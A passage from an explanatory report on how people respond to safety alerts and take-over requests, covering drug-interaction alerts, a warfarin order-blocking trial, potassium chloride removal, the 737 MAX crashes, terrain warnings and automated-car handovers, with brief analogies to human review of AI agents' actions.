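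Better detection barely helps, while reducing false alerts makes a large difference. A hospital that tightens its criteria will probably lose some true alerts as well, as in the last row, where three dangerous orders pass without an alert instead of one. The change can still be worthwhile. Doctors who accept 10 percent of the original alerts stop 0.9 dangerous orders, and they would stop as many under the tighter criteria if they accepted 13 percent of the alerts. The same calculation applies to an AI agent's permission requests and to any other prompts that are usually false alarms.

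### Whether fewer alerts get more attention

There is limited evidence that doctors respond better to fewer alerts. The practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out unimportant interaction alerts, and prescribers accepted 40 percent of the 24,849 that remained. That rate is well above what one would expect from the reviews, but the study had no unscreened alerts for comparison. The 2024 meta-analysis, by contrast, found high override rates even after hospitals had substantially reduced the number of alerts.

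Hospitals can also sort alerts by importance and interrupt doctors only for the serious ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at each of three levels stopped a prescription at a specialty hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 percent of 3,427 prescriptions, warnings stopped 54 percent of 68,341, and reminders stopped 517 of 52,146, or 1 percent. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so some of the gap may reflect how serious doctors thought each problem was.

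The better-designed studies also give some support to targeted alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) includes a Dutch randomized trial of drug-interaction alerts tailored to intensive care. The alerts reduced the prescribing of high-risk drug combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American evidence review, finds moderate evidence that improved or targeted systems reduce both prescribing errors and harm from drugs. For prescribing alerts in general, it rates the strength of the evidence on harm as low.

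Alerts can therefore be worth having even when doctors override most of them. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. But the proportion was lower among randomized trials (8 of 13) than among other designs (50 of 56), most studies fell short on quality, and only about ten measured patient outcomes. Melissa Baysari, a human factors researcher at the University of Sydney, is more skeptical. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, she argues that there is little proof, especially from hospitals, that alerts affect what clinicians do or how their patients fare.

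In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found it problematic to turn off the alerts that doctors nearly always override for a whole hospital, because doctors differ in what they know about drugs and departments differ in how routinely they monitor patients. An alert that a kidney specialist doesn't need might give a surgeon new information. The researchers also questioned whether some of the reasons for suppressing alerts were safe.

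### A randomized trial of a nearly hard stop

Another way to get a response is to make the doctor answer the alert. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his team tested this with alerts about prescribing warfarin alongside a group of common painkillers that includes ibuprofen, a combination that can cause bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a passive commercial alert with one that clinicians had to answer. Requiring an answer made no difference, as clinicians gave the desired response to 28 percent of the passive alerts and 25 percent of those that required an answer.

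Strom's team also tested an alert that came much closer to blocking orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, quotes him as calling this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter." If a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together, the clinician saw a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could then enter that the antibiotic was to prevent a certain kind of pneumonia, or bypass the software by telephoning the pharmacist. The team called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because a determined clinician could still get the drug.

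The researchers randomly assigned half of 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the intervention group and the rest to the control group. The analysis included 1,971 of the clinicians, of whom 1,872 were resident physicians and 99 were nurse practitioners. In the control group, a pharmacist called the prescriber to recommend against the combination, as was already the practice at both hospitals. The trial therefore compared the block with a phone call, which is arguably a stronger warning than a pop-up.

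Between August 9, 2006, and February 13, 2007, the clinicians placed 8,826 orders for the two drugs. The software registered 437 alerts. The team analyzed 342 of them as separate events and counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded as desired to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) in the intervention group and 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an undesired response were 88 percent lower with the block (95 percent confidence interval, about 67 to 96 percent lower).

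The ten-minute limit may have favored the block and could explain some of the fourfold difference. The window appears at once, whereas a pharmacist has to notice the order and reach the prescriber, and a change of mind half an hour later would not have counted. Even with the block, clinicians reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts.

The trial ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the intervention group had received necessary treatment late: the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, but an untreated infection can spread, and a patient who goes without warfarin can develop a clot. The university's ethics board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. It allowed the study only with monitoring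 for harm. The researchers had planned to measure delayed antibiotics and accidental interruption of warfarin, according to a copy of the trial's registration at MedPath.

It is hard to say whether the block did more good than harm. If clinicians in the intervention group had responded at the control group's rate, they would have heeded about 26 alerts instead of 111. The block therefore prevented roughly 85 reorders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 reorders prevented. But nobody knows how many of those 85 patients would have bled, because the main outcome was what clinicians ordered. Avoiding one serious bleed might outweigh four harmless delays, but if a delay led to even one death, the block could have done more harm than good.

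The block refused the order by default, which was safe for many patients but not for those who needed both drugs. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at its hospitals receive the combination, sometimes for good reason, as in some patients with HIV. The hospitals kept the pharmacist's phone call. In HCPLive, Strom recommended using hard stops "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative, citing the example of a pregnant woman whose doctor prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

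A gentler redesign, which the trial did not test, might have worked better for warfarin. The danger from this combination usually builds up over days, so the software could let the first dose through and hold later ones until a pharmacist had reviewed the order. The patient would get treatment on time, and there would be hours instead of seconds for the review.

### Removing concentrated potassium chloride

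Hospitals routinely treat low potassium with an infusion of diluted potassium chloride. Injecting the concentrated solution straight into a vein can stop the heart within minutes. Wards used to stock the concentrate so that nurses could dilute it themselves. In 1998 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported on ten deaths from wrongly administered potassium chloride. Eight followed direct infusion of the concentrate, and in six of those, staff had mistaken it for another drug, mainly because the packages looked alike.

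Like Martinez with his tire in section 1, a nurse who believes she is holding salt water does not know that the warning applies to her. Once she has injected the concentrate, she may have too little time to save the patient. The commission urged hospitals to take the concentrate off the wards. The pharmacy can then supply prediluted bags, so a nurse who picks up the wrong container is not holding a lethal dose.

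The change came later in some places. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* describes Assaf Harofeh Medical Center, an Israeli hospital with more than 800 beds. Until recently, the hospital had supplied the concentrate to every ward in the routine weekly order. Wards kept it in separate cupboards with a sticker marking it as a high-alert drug, and nurses added the required dose to the infusion bag. The hospital reconsidered this arrangement as part of its effort to gain international accreditation. It used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which staff list the ways a process can go wrong and score the risk of each. The scores are staff estimates and do not measure how many patients a new policy saves.

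Patient-safety organizations commonly credit removal with a sharp fall in reported deaths. The fall is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weak. It comes largely from incident reports, which hospitals may not file, and it lacks a comparison group of hospitals that kept the concentrate. Hospitals also improved labels and bought more ready-mixed bags, so the effect of removal is hard to isolate. A single hospital's record can't settle the question because these deaths are rare. If a hospital had a 1 in 50 chance of such a death each year, it would have an 82 percent chance of seeing none in the ten years after removal, even if removal had no effect.

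The argument for removal therefore depends mostly on how the accident happens. A nurse cannot inject potassium from an ampoule that isn't on the ward, however tired or rushed she is. That reasoning seems strong enough to act on without a trial, particularly since most wards lose little by getting their potassium ready-mixed. Much better data supported the Philadelphia block, but those data covered what doctors ordered, and the effect of those orders on patients' health was less certain.

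Removing concentrated potassium from wards doesn't eliminate the hazard from the hospital, because pharmacists still handle it and intensive care patients may need potassium quickly and in large doses. A diluted bag can also go to the wrong patient or run too fast, so intensive care units need further protection. Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards*, reviewed 11 years of incident reports from Finnish intensive care units. They selected typical potassium errors that had harmed patients and asked a panel of experts to propose safeguards.

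### Whether the hierarchy of controls fits hospitals

Health services have adopted the hierarchy of controls from industry. England's National Health Service (NHS) has encouraged its patient safety specialists to use it when choosing between measures, according to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* applies a shortened version to grade the recommendations that mental health services make after an incident.

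In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (2017), Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods doubt that the NIOSH hierarchy of controls belongs in hospitals. They studied four NHS hospital teams that had learned to look for hazards before anyone got hurt. Two teams worked on medication safety, one on sepsis and one on blood clots. The teams planned 42 measures, which the researchers sorted into the hierarchy's five levels. Thirty-five were administrative, such as training, clearer roles or a trolley stocked with equipment for sepsis. Six were engineering controls, including software that held a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. One was a substitution, which replaced several types of pump with a single standard one, and none eliminated a hazard.

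Liberati and colleagues suspect that the hierarchy is a poor guide to what works in a hospital, rather than that hospital teams are bad at finding strong measures. They give three reasons. The hierarchy groups all training together as weak, although a lecture and a realistic team simulation differ greatly, and training is a key part of some successful safety programs. It doesn't account for how well a measure fits its hazard. If staff make mistakes because they don't know a procedure, teaching them may achieve more than new equipment. It also leaves out whether managers support a measure and respected clinicians accept it, which can decide whether anyone keeps using it. Liberati and colleagues would prefer to classify measures without ranking them and to judge each by how well it fits the problem and the setting.

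Their data do not fully support their conclusion. They counted the measures that teams planned but did not compare how well the strong and weak ones worked, so the hierarchy could still be right even if teams preferred administrative measures. Teams may have preferred them only because they are easier to introduce, since nurses and doctors on a ward can quickly rearrange a trolley but usually can't rewrite the prescribing software.

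The point about fit is more convincing, and it explains why the results differed for potassium and warfarin. Ordinary wards rarely need concentrated potassium at the bedside, so a hospital can remove it from all of them. But some patients need warfarin and the antibiotic together, so software that blocks the combination has to identify those patients or refer their cases to a pharmacist quickly.

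## Boeing 737 MAX: pilots expected to diagnose a fault in seconds

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of takeoff, killing all 346 people on board. Both times a faulty sensor caused flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize such a fault and stop it within about four seconds. Airline pilots are better placed to catch a machine's mistake than most people who review AI agents, because they work in pairs, practice emergencies in simulators and are already paying attention when something goes wrong.

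### What the software did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. These engines tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. American rules require the control column to become harder to pull as a stall approaches, but the MAX's column felt too light in some maneuvers. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

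MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily.

Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed again, however far the stabilizer had already moved. Unless the pilots fully reversed each push, several together could tilt the stabilizer so far that pulling on the column no longer raised the nose. To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches between their seats. They then had to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

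### The two flights

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of safety recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes both flights using the preliminary accident reports. On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one from the start. As the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, came on. His speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and the crew asked air traffic control for the correct figures before MCAS had activated.

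Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, or about once every 18 seconds. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, when they did not trim back far enough, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

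On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault and landed safely. After the system had pushed the nose down several times, the captain turned it off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. So pilots could diagnose the fault in flight, but this crew took much longer than a few seconds.

Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the signs of a faulty sensor and instructed pilots to set the cutout switches to off and leave them there. The FAA called this an interim step while Boeing worked on the software. In the meantime, every MAX kept flying with the hazard, and safety depended on pilots remembering the new instructions.

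On March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, and a general caution alert came on. After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain reversed part of this push before MCAS pushed again. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them.

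The crew had found the right procedure, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the electric trim back on, perhaps to help raise the nose. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

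American and French investigators later criticized Ethiopia's final report for saying too little about the crew's performance. The pilots may well have made mistakes, but the NTSB points out that experts generally agree designers should limit the consequences of any human error.

### Four seconds in the assumptions, more than ten in the simulator

Before the FAA approves an aircraft, the manufacturer rates the severity of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A more severe rating requires stronger protection. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it could make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload.

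The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily notice the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued. The NTSB notes that these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure within four seconds. An international panel of regulators looked for studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none. It also noted that pilots may take significantly longer in real accidents.

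Boeing had contrary evidence from its own 2012 simulator test of a runaway stabilizer during a tight turn. One pilot, helped by a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and judged the failure "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the failure's rating, assuming that not all pilots would recognize the problem quickly enough.

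Boeing cited the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA about it. The program's chief engineer and its general manager both said they did not know of the result while they ran the program.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and one pilot's slow response is weak evidence of how often airline crews would fail. But it did show that four seconds was not a safe upper limit. Even if Boeing had doubled the figure, as the nuclear regulator's fire panel recommended for manual actions, it would have allowed only eight seconds.

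The simulator tests also made the task easier than it would be in flight. Boeing's testers moved the stabilizer without simulating the failed sensor that might cause the movement, so their pilots faced one unusual event, with no stick shaker and no conflicting speed and altitude readings. The NTSB found that Boeing had never evaluated how the combined alerts could affect pilots' ability to choose the right procedure. On the earlier Lion Air flight, the alerts together obscured the fault, as alarms had at Three Mile Island, and the crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer.

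The assumed response time also affected the design. According to the House committee, Boeing's hazard assessment didn't rate the failure as severe enough to require a second sensor. Boeing in effect relied on pilots to respond quickly instead of adding a second sensor, which could have made their speed unimportant.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after Boeing had given the software more power to move the stabilizer, a test flight led to concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. An engineer replied that a pilot could counter MCAS and end up badly out of trim, but he did not consider this a safety issue. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had believed crews could manage repeated activation with familiar techniques. That belief had some basis, since pilots train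 for a runaway stabilizer, but Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two unopposed activations.

Congress has since passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that their designs use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. The requirement, in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, takes effect once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations.

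### The repair, part by part

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2020) required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The table sorts the main changes by whether they meet that aim.

| Change | Effect | Type |
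|---|---|---|
| Compare both sensors | MCAS stays off if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Hazard removal |
| Allow one activation | MCAS pushes once and cannot push again until the measured angle returns to a low value | Hazard removal |
| Limit its authority | The stabilizer stops while pilots can still control the nose with the column alone | Hazard removal |
| Monitor the flight computers | The system detects and shuts off wrong stabilizer commands | Hazard removal, through an automatic guard |
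| Sensor-disagreement alert on every aircraft | Pilots learn that the two sensors differ | Warning |
| Eight new or revised procedures | Pilots have better instructions for faults | Instruction, ranked with or below warnings |
| Training for all MAX pilots | Pilots practice recognizing and handling the faults | Training, ranked with or below warnings |
| Calibration checks on sensors | Mechanics are more likely to catch a bad sensor | Procedure, which depends on the mechanic |

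The first three changes overlap. Comparing the sensors protects against one bad sensor, as in both crashes. If both sensors gave the same wrong reading, MCAS would still push the nose down, but only once, and a pilot could correct it by pulling back on the control column. Turning MCAS off when the sensors disagree is a safe default because the aircraft can fly without it. The FAA reports that tests found acceptable stall behavior with and without the system. *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, in Leeham News, stresses that MCAS needed only small changes for a false activation to cause no trouble.

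Boeing added the monitor because reviewers looked beyond the two accidents and found an extremely unlikely computer fault that would also have required a pilot to react in time. The fault was rare enough that a checklist could have covered it, but the FAA required a design that did not depend on the pilot's reaction time.

The sensor-disagreement alert should have worked on every MAX from the start, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. It might have helped the accident crews understand why their instruments disagreed, but it would have added to several other alerts and would not have shown which sensor was wrong or that MCAS was about to act.

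Between the two crashes, MAX pilots had the new instructions, but their aircraft did not have the new software. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches named in those instructions and still crashed. Pilots who know the procedure may therefore still run out of time, although one flight is not enough to estimate how often the instructions would fail. With the repaired software, a crew in the same situation would still have to deal with a false stall warning and unreliable readings, but MCAS would not be pushing the nose down at the same time.

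### The dispute over crew alerts

Congress also tried to improve the warnings. A 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 27, 2022, unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Under the U.S. Code, such a system must distinguish urgent warnings from cautions and advisories and help the crew decide what to do first. The 737's older design did not meet this standard. The smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached.

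Boeing wanted the deadline lifted. It had more than 1,000 orders for the two versions and, according to American Machinist's *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline* (2022), reportedly threatened to cancel both versions. Some aviation unions warned that jobs were at risk. Boeing also argued that pilots who move between versions of the 737 are safer if every version gives the same alerts.

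Claims Journal (2022) reported that the other side included relatives of people killed in the crashes, committee chairman Peter DeFazio, and Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. The accidents supported their case because the crews had received several alerts at once, with no indication of which mattered most. The NTSB had called for tools to fix this problem.

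Congress settled the matter in December 2022 with a compromise drafted by Senator Maria Cantwell. It exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 law, and in return required two improvements on every MAX at Boeing's expense: a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements, and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed alerts. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reported that many in the industry already expected these upgrades across the fleet, so Boeing may have conceded little.

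For a failed sensor, the compromise may be better than the original rule. A computer comparing two sensors can detect that one is wrong but needs a third source to identify which. Pilots can then silence an alert they know to be false and concentrate on the rest. The off switch adds a small hazard, because a confused pilot could silence a true stall warning. For faults unrelated to these sensors, MAX pilots must still sort through the alerts with less help than a modern system would give.

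The improvements are also slow to reach aircraft, because their deadlines are counted from the certification of the MAX 10. The FAA certified it on October 20, 2026, according to the Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Newly built MAX aircraft therefore need both improvements from October 2027, and the whole fleet needs them by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. The software repair that removed the hazard reached the fleet much sooner.

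### Terrain warnings: an urgent alert that worked

Aviation also offers good evidence that an urgent warning can save lives. Pilots in cloud or darkness sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descending toward Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then required large airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots to pull up when they are too close to the ground.

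Crashes into terrain had been among the main causes of death in airline accidents. They became much rarer in the United States in the years after the rule, and also declined in other countries that adopted the system. The whole decline cannot be attributed to the warning, because nobody ran a controlled trial and controllers gained their own low-altitude alerts in the same period, but few specialists doubt that it prevented many crashes.

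The early systems gave many false warnings, and crews sometimes doubted true ones. In 1983 an Avianca 747 hit high ground near Madrid, killing 181 people, after the crew failed to respond adequately to the alert. Makers later reduced the false warnings, so pilots had more reason to believe the warnings they heard.

A pilot who hears "pull up" also doesn't have to diagnose anything. She applies full power, raises the nose and climbs, and can find out afterward why the alarm sounded. Pilots practice this response in simulators until it is nearly automatic. For the time test, this means she needs only enough time to notice the alarm and act, because she did most of the understanding and deciding in training. If the alarm is false, the unnecessary climb usually wastes little more than some fuel and time.

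On the MAX accident flights, the stick shaker falsely warned of a stall, and several alerts called for different checklists. To respond correctly, the crews had to recognize that the stabilizer was moving when it should not have been. They had trained for a runaway stabilizer, but not for one masked by other alerts.

Even a good warning must leave enough time to act. In December 1995 an American Airlines 757 was descending among mountains toward Cali, Colombia, when its terrain warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots reacted almost at once but did not retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that they had raised to help the aircraft descend. The aircraft struck a ridge, killing 159 people. Early terrain warning systems measured only the distance to the ground directly below, so they could not detect a mountain ahead. From the late 1990s, newer systems compared the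 aircraft's position with a stored map, which could give pilots up to about a minute of warning.

A company could design a similar alert for AI agents. It would reserve the alert for a few actions, such as deleting a live database, keep false alarms rare, and train reviewers to always respond by putting the action on hold. A mistaken hold usually only delays the action. But if a hold is almost always the right response, software can apply it without waiting for a reviewer. Since 2014, the U.S. Air Force has similarly fitted F-16 fighters with a system that pulls the aircraft away from terrain when the pilot does not, and it credits the system with saving several pilots.

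## Partly automated cars: drivers called back to the wheel

Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance from the car ahead, but they still need a driver to take over in situations they can't handle. The driver may have to take the wheel within seconds, after half an hour with almost nothing to do. Unlike the 737 pilots, she has no colleague beside her and has probably never practiced the emergency in a simulator.

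The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. In a Level 2 car, the driver must watch the road constantly and step in whenever necessary, even if no warning sounds. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. A Level 3 car lets the driver look away and do something else. It has to detect its own limits and sound a take-over request when the driver must resume driving.

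The review window begins with the take-over request at Level 3, but at Level 2 it begins when a hazard comes into view, so a driver looking at her phone can lose most of the window without knowing it has begun. Level 2 cars also give attention reminders, but these respond to what the driver is doing with her hands or eyes and usually give no information about the road.

### Five or seven seconds of notice

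Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), tested take-over requests on 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The simulated car drove itself along a three-lane highway at 120 km/h while the drivers did a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it sounded a request. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed an accident blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up.

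Half of the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had 7. At that speed a car covers 167 meters in 5 seconds and 233 meters in 7. Another group drove the same route with no automation and no warning. The table gives average results for the drivers the researchers kept in the analysis.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
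| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Acceleration in the maneuver, after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Acceleration in the maneuver, driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

The drivers coming out of automation braked and swerved two to three times as hard as those who had been driving all along, although these times alone suggest that even 5 seconds is enough. In the 5-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Gold and colleagues had kept the middle lane empty, and they note that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups.

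Drivers returning from automation with 7 seconds of notice also maneuvered harder than manual drivers with only 5, so the two extra seconds did not make up for having been away from the driving task. The groups were small, with only 13 manual drivers in the analysis, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much 7 seconds of notice improves on 5.

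### Average times and slow drivers

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry.

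Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the influences on this time. Its base case is an urgent request, with sound, to a driver who is looking at a fixed screen and has no other traffic to consider. The model's average for this case is 2.15 seconds. The table shows how that average changes when one condition changes.

| Change to the base case | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| The request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
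| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| She has to consider other traffic | 2.58 s |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| She is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The situation is moderately urgent | 2.75 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

Experiments that compared conditions directly found larger effects for some of these factors. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to drivers' take-over time on average, and having their eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested closed eyes. Drivers were one second faster on their second take-over than on their first. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions with more caution.

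Drivers take longer to retake control when they have more time, so the time required in the time test depends partly on the time available. An average from an unhurried experiment includes time drivers didn't need, and therefore overstates the minimum. An average from an emergency may leave out time for the mirror checks that a careful driver would want to make.

The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the ones likely to crash. Suppose take-over times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve that often fits reaction times. About 1 driver in 50 would then need more than 7 seconds, and about 1 in 370 would need more than 10. Real drivers may do worse, because the curve doesn't specifically account for drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages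 to set a safe amount of notice. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, many tested the same people repeatedly, and the averages left out participants who never responded.

Zhang and colleagues advise engineers to favor redesign over better warnings. A request to take over needs sound or vibration, since drivers can overlook a picture on a screen, but beyond that the researchers expect new kinds of request to bring only small gains. They recommend preparing and training drivers, and giving them more time by using longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles.

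### Quick hands and slow understanding

A driver who hasn't been watching the road can grab the wheel before she has found the hazard. To choose well between braking and changing lanes, she also has to find out how fast the traffic ahead is moving, whether the next lane is free and who is behind her. Measuring only the time until she touches the wheel therefore leaves out part of the time she needs to understand the road.

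*Getting the Driver back into the Loop* draws the same distinction from earlier research. In simple traffic, drivers can steady the car within a few seconds of a request to take over, but they benefit from more time for tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes. In some experiments reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, mental workload and short notice led drivers to respond quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard. A very short take-over time can therefore be a bad sign, as can a reviewer's very quick click on an approval button.

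### A car that stops when nobody answers

UN Regulation 157 does not rely on drivers to take over quickly, or at all. Since January 2021, it has applied to Level 3 lane-keeping systems in countries that have adopted it, including Japan and members of the European Union. The United States does not use it. The regulation allows these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the speed limit for these systems from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

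If the car knows in advance that its permitted stretch of road will end, it must request a take-over early enough to stop before that point even if the driver doesn't respond. If something unexpected comes up, such as roadworks, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request has to become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

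At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 meters during those 10 seconds and another 35 while braking, about 200 in all. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 meters and another 163 while braking, about 520 in all. The manufacturer needs sensors, maps and backup systems that can keep the car safe over that distance with nobody driving.

Ten seconds is well above the average take-over time and longer than the notice Gold's drivers had. It would still be too short for some people, but if a driver needs 12 seconds, the car will be slowing down rather than about to crash. Boeing had no such fallback if its four-second assumption proved wrong. The stop is a safe default in the sense of section 1, and it also protects a driver who has fainted.

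The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond. She must stay in the seat with her belt fastened. The car looks for signs of activity, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, and warns her if it finds too few. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car makes a take-over request, and it stops if she does not respond.

Stopping is safer than driving on without a driver, but a car stopped in a highway lane blocks traffic and can cause a rear-end collision, particularly at night or just beyond a bend. The rule also limits where the car can drive itself, because the car isn't allowed to rely on a person to take over at the last moment. The manufacturer has to pay for more equipment, and customers get a system they can use on fewer roads.

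The default can also fail. If a pedestrian runs onto the highway, the car can't give the driver 10 seconds, so the regulation requires it to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. A severe fault may force the car to begin stopping at once. Most seriously, the car can request a takeover or stop only for a problem it has detected. If its sensors misread the road without registering an error, it drives on and the driver gets no signal. The driver can also end a safe stop too early by grabbing the wheel in alarm before she understands the traffic around her.

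### Crashes with Autopilot engaged

A Level 2 system like Autopilot relies on the driver to notice what the car misses. The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined how well this worked in an investigation that began after Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Investigators set many aside because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the data were too poor.

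In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In another 145, the car lost grip, often on wet roads. In 111 more, the driver seems to have turned off the automatic steering by accident while cruise control kept the car moving.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

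| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

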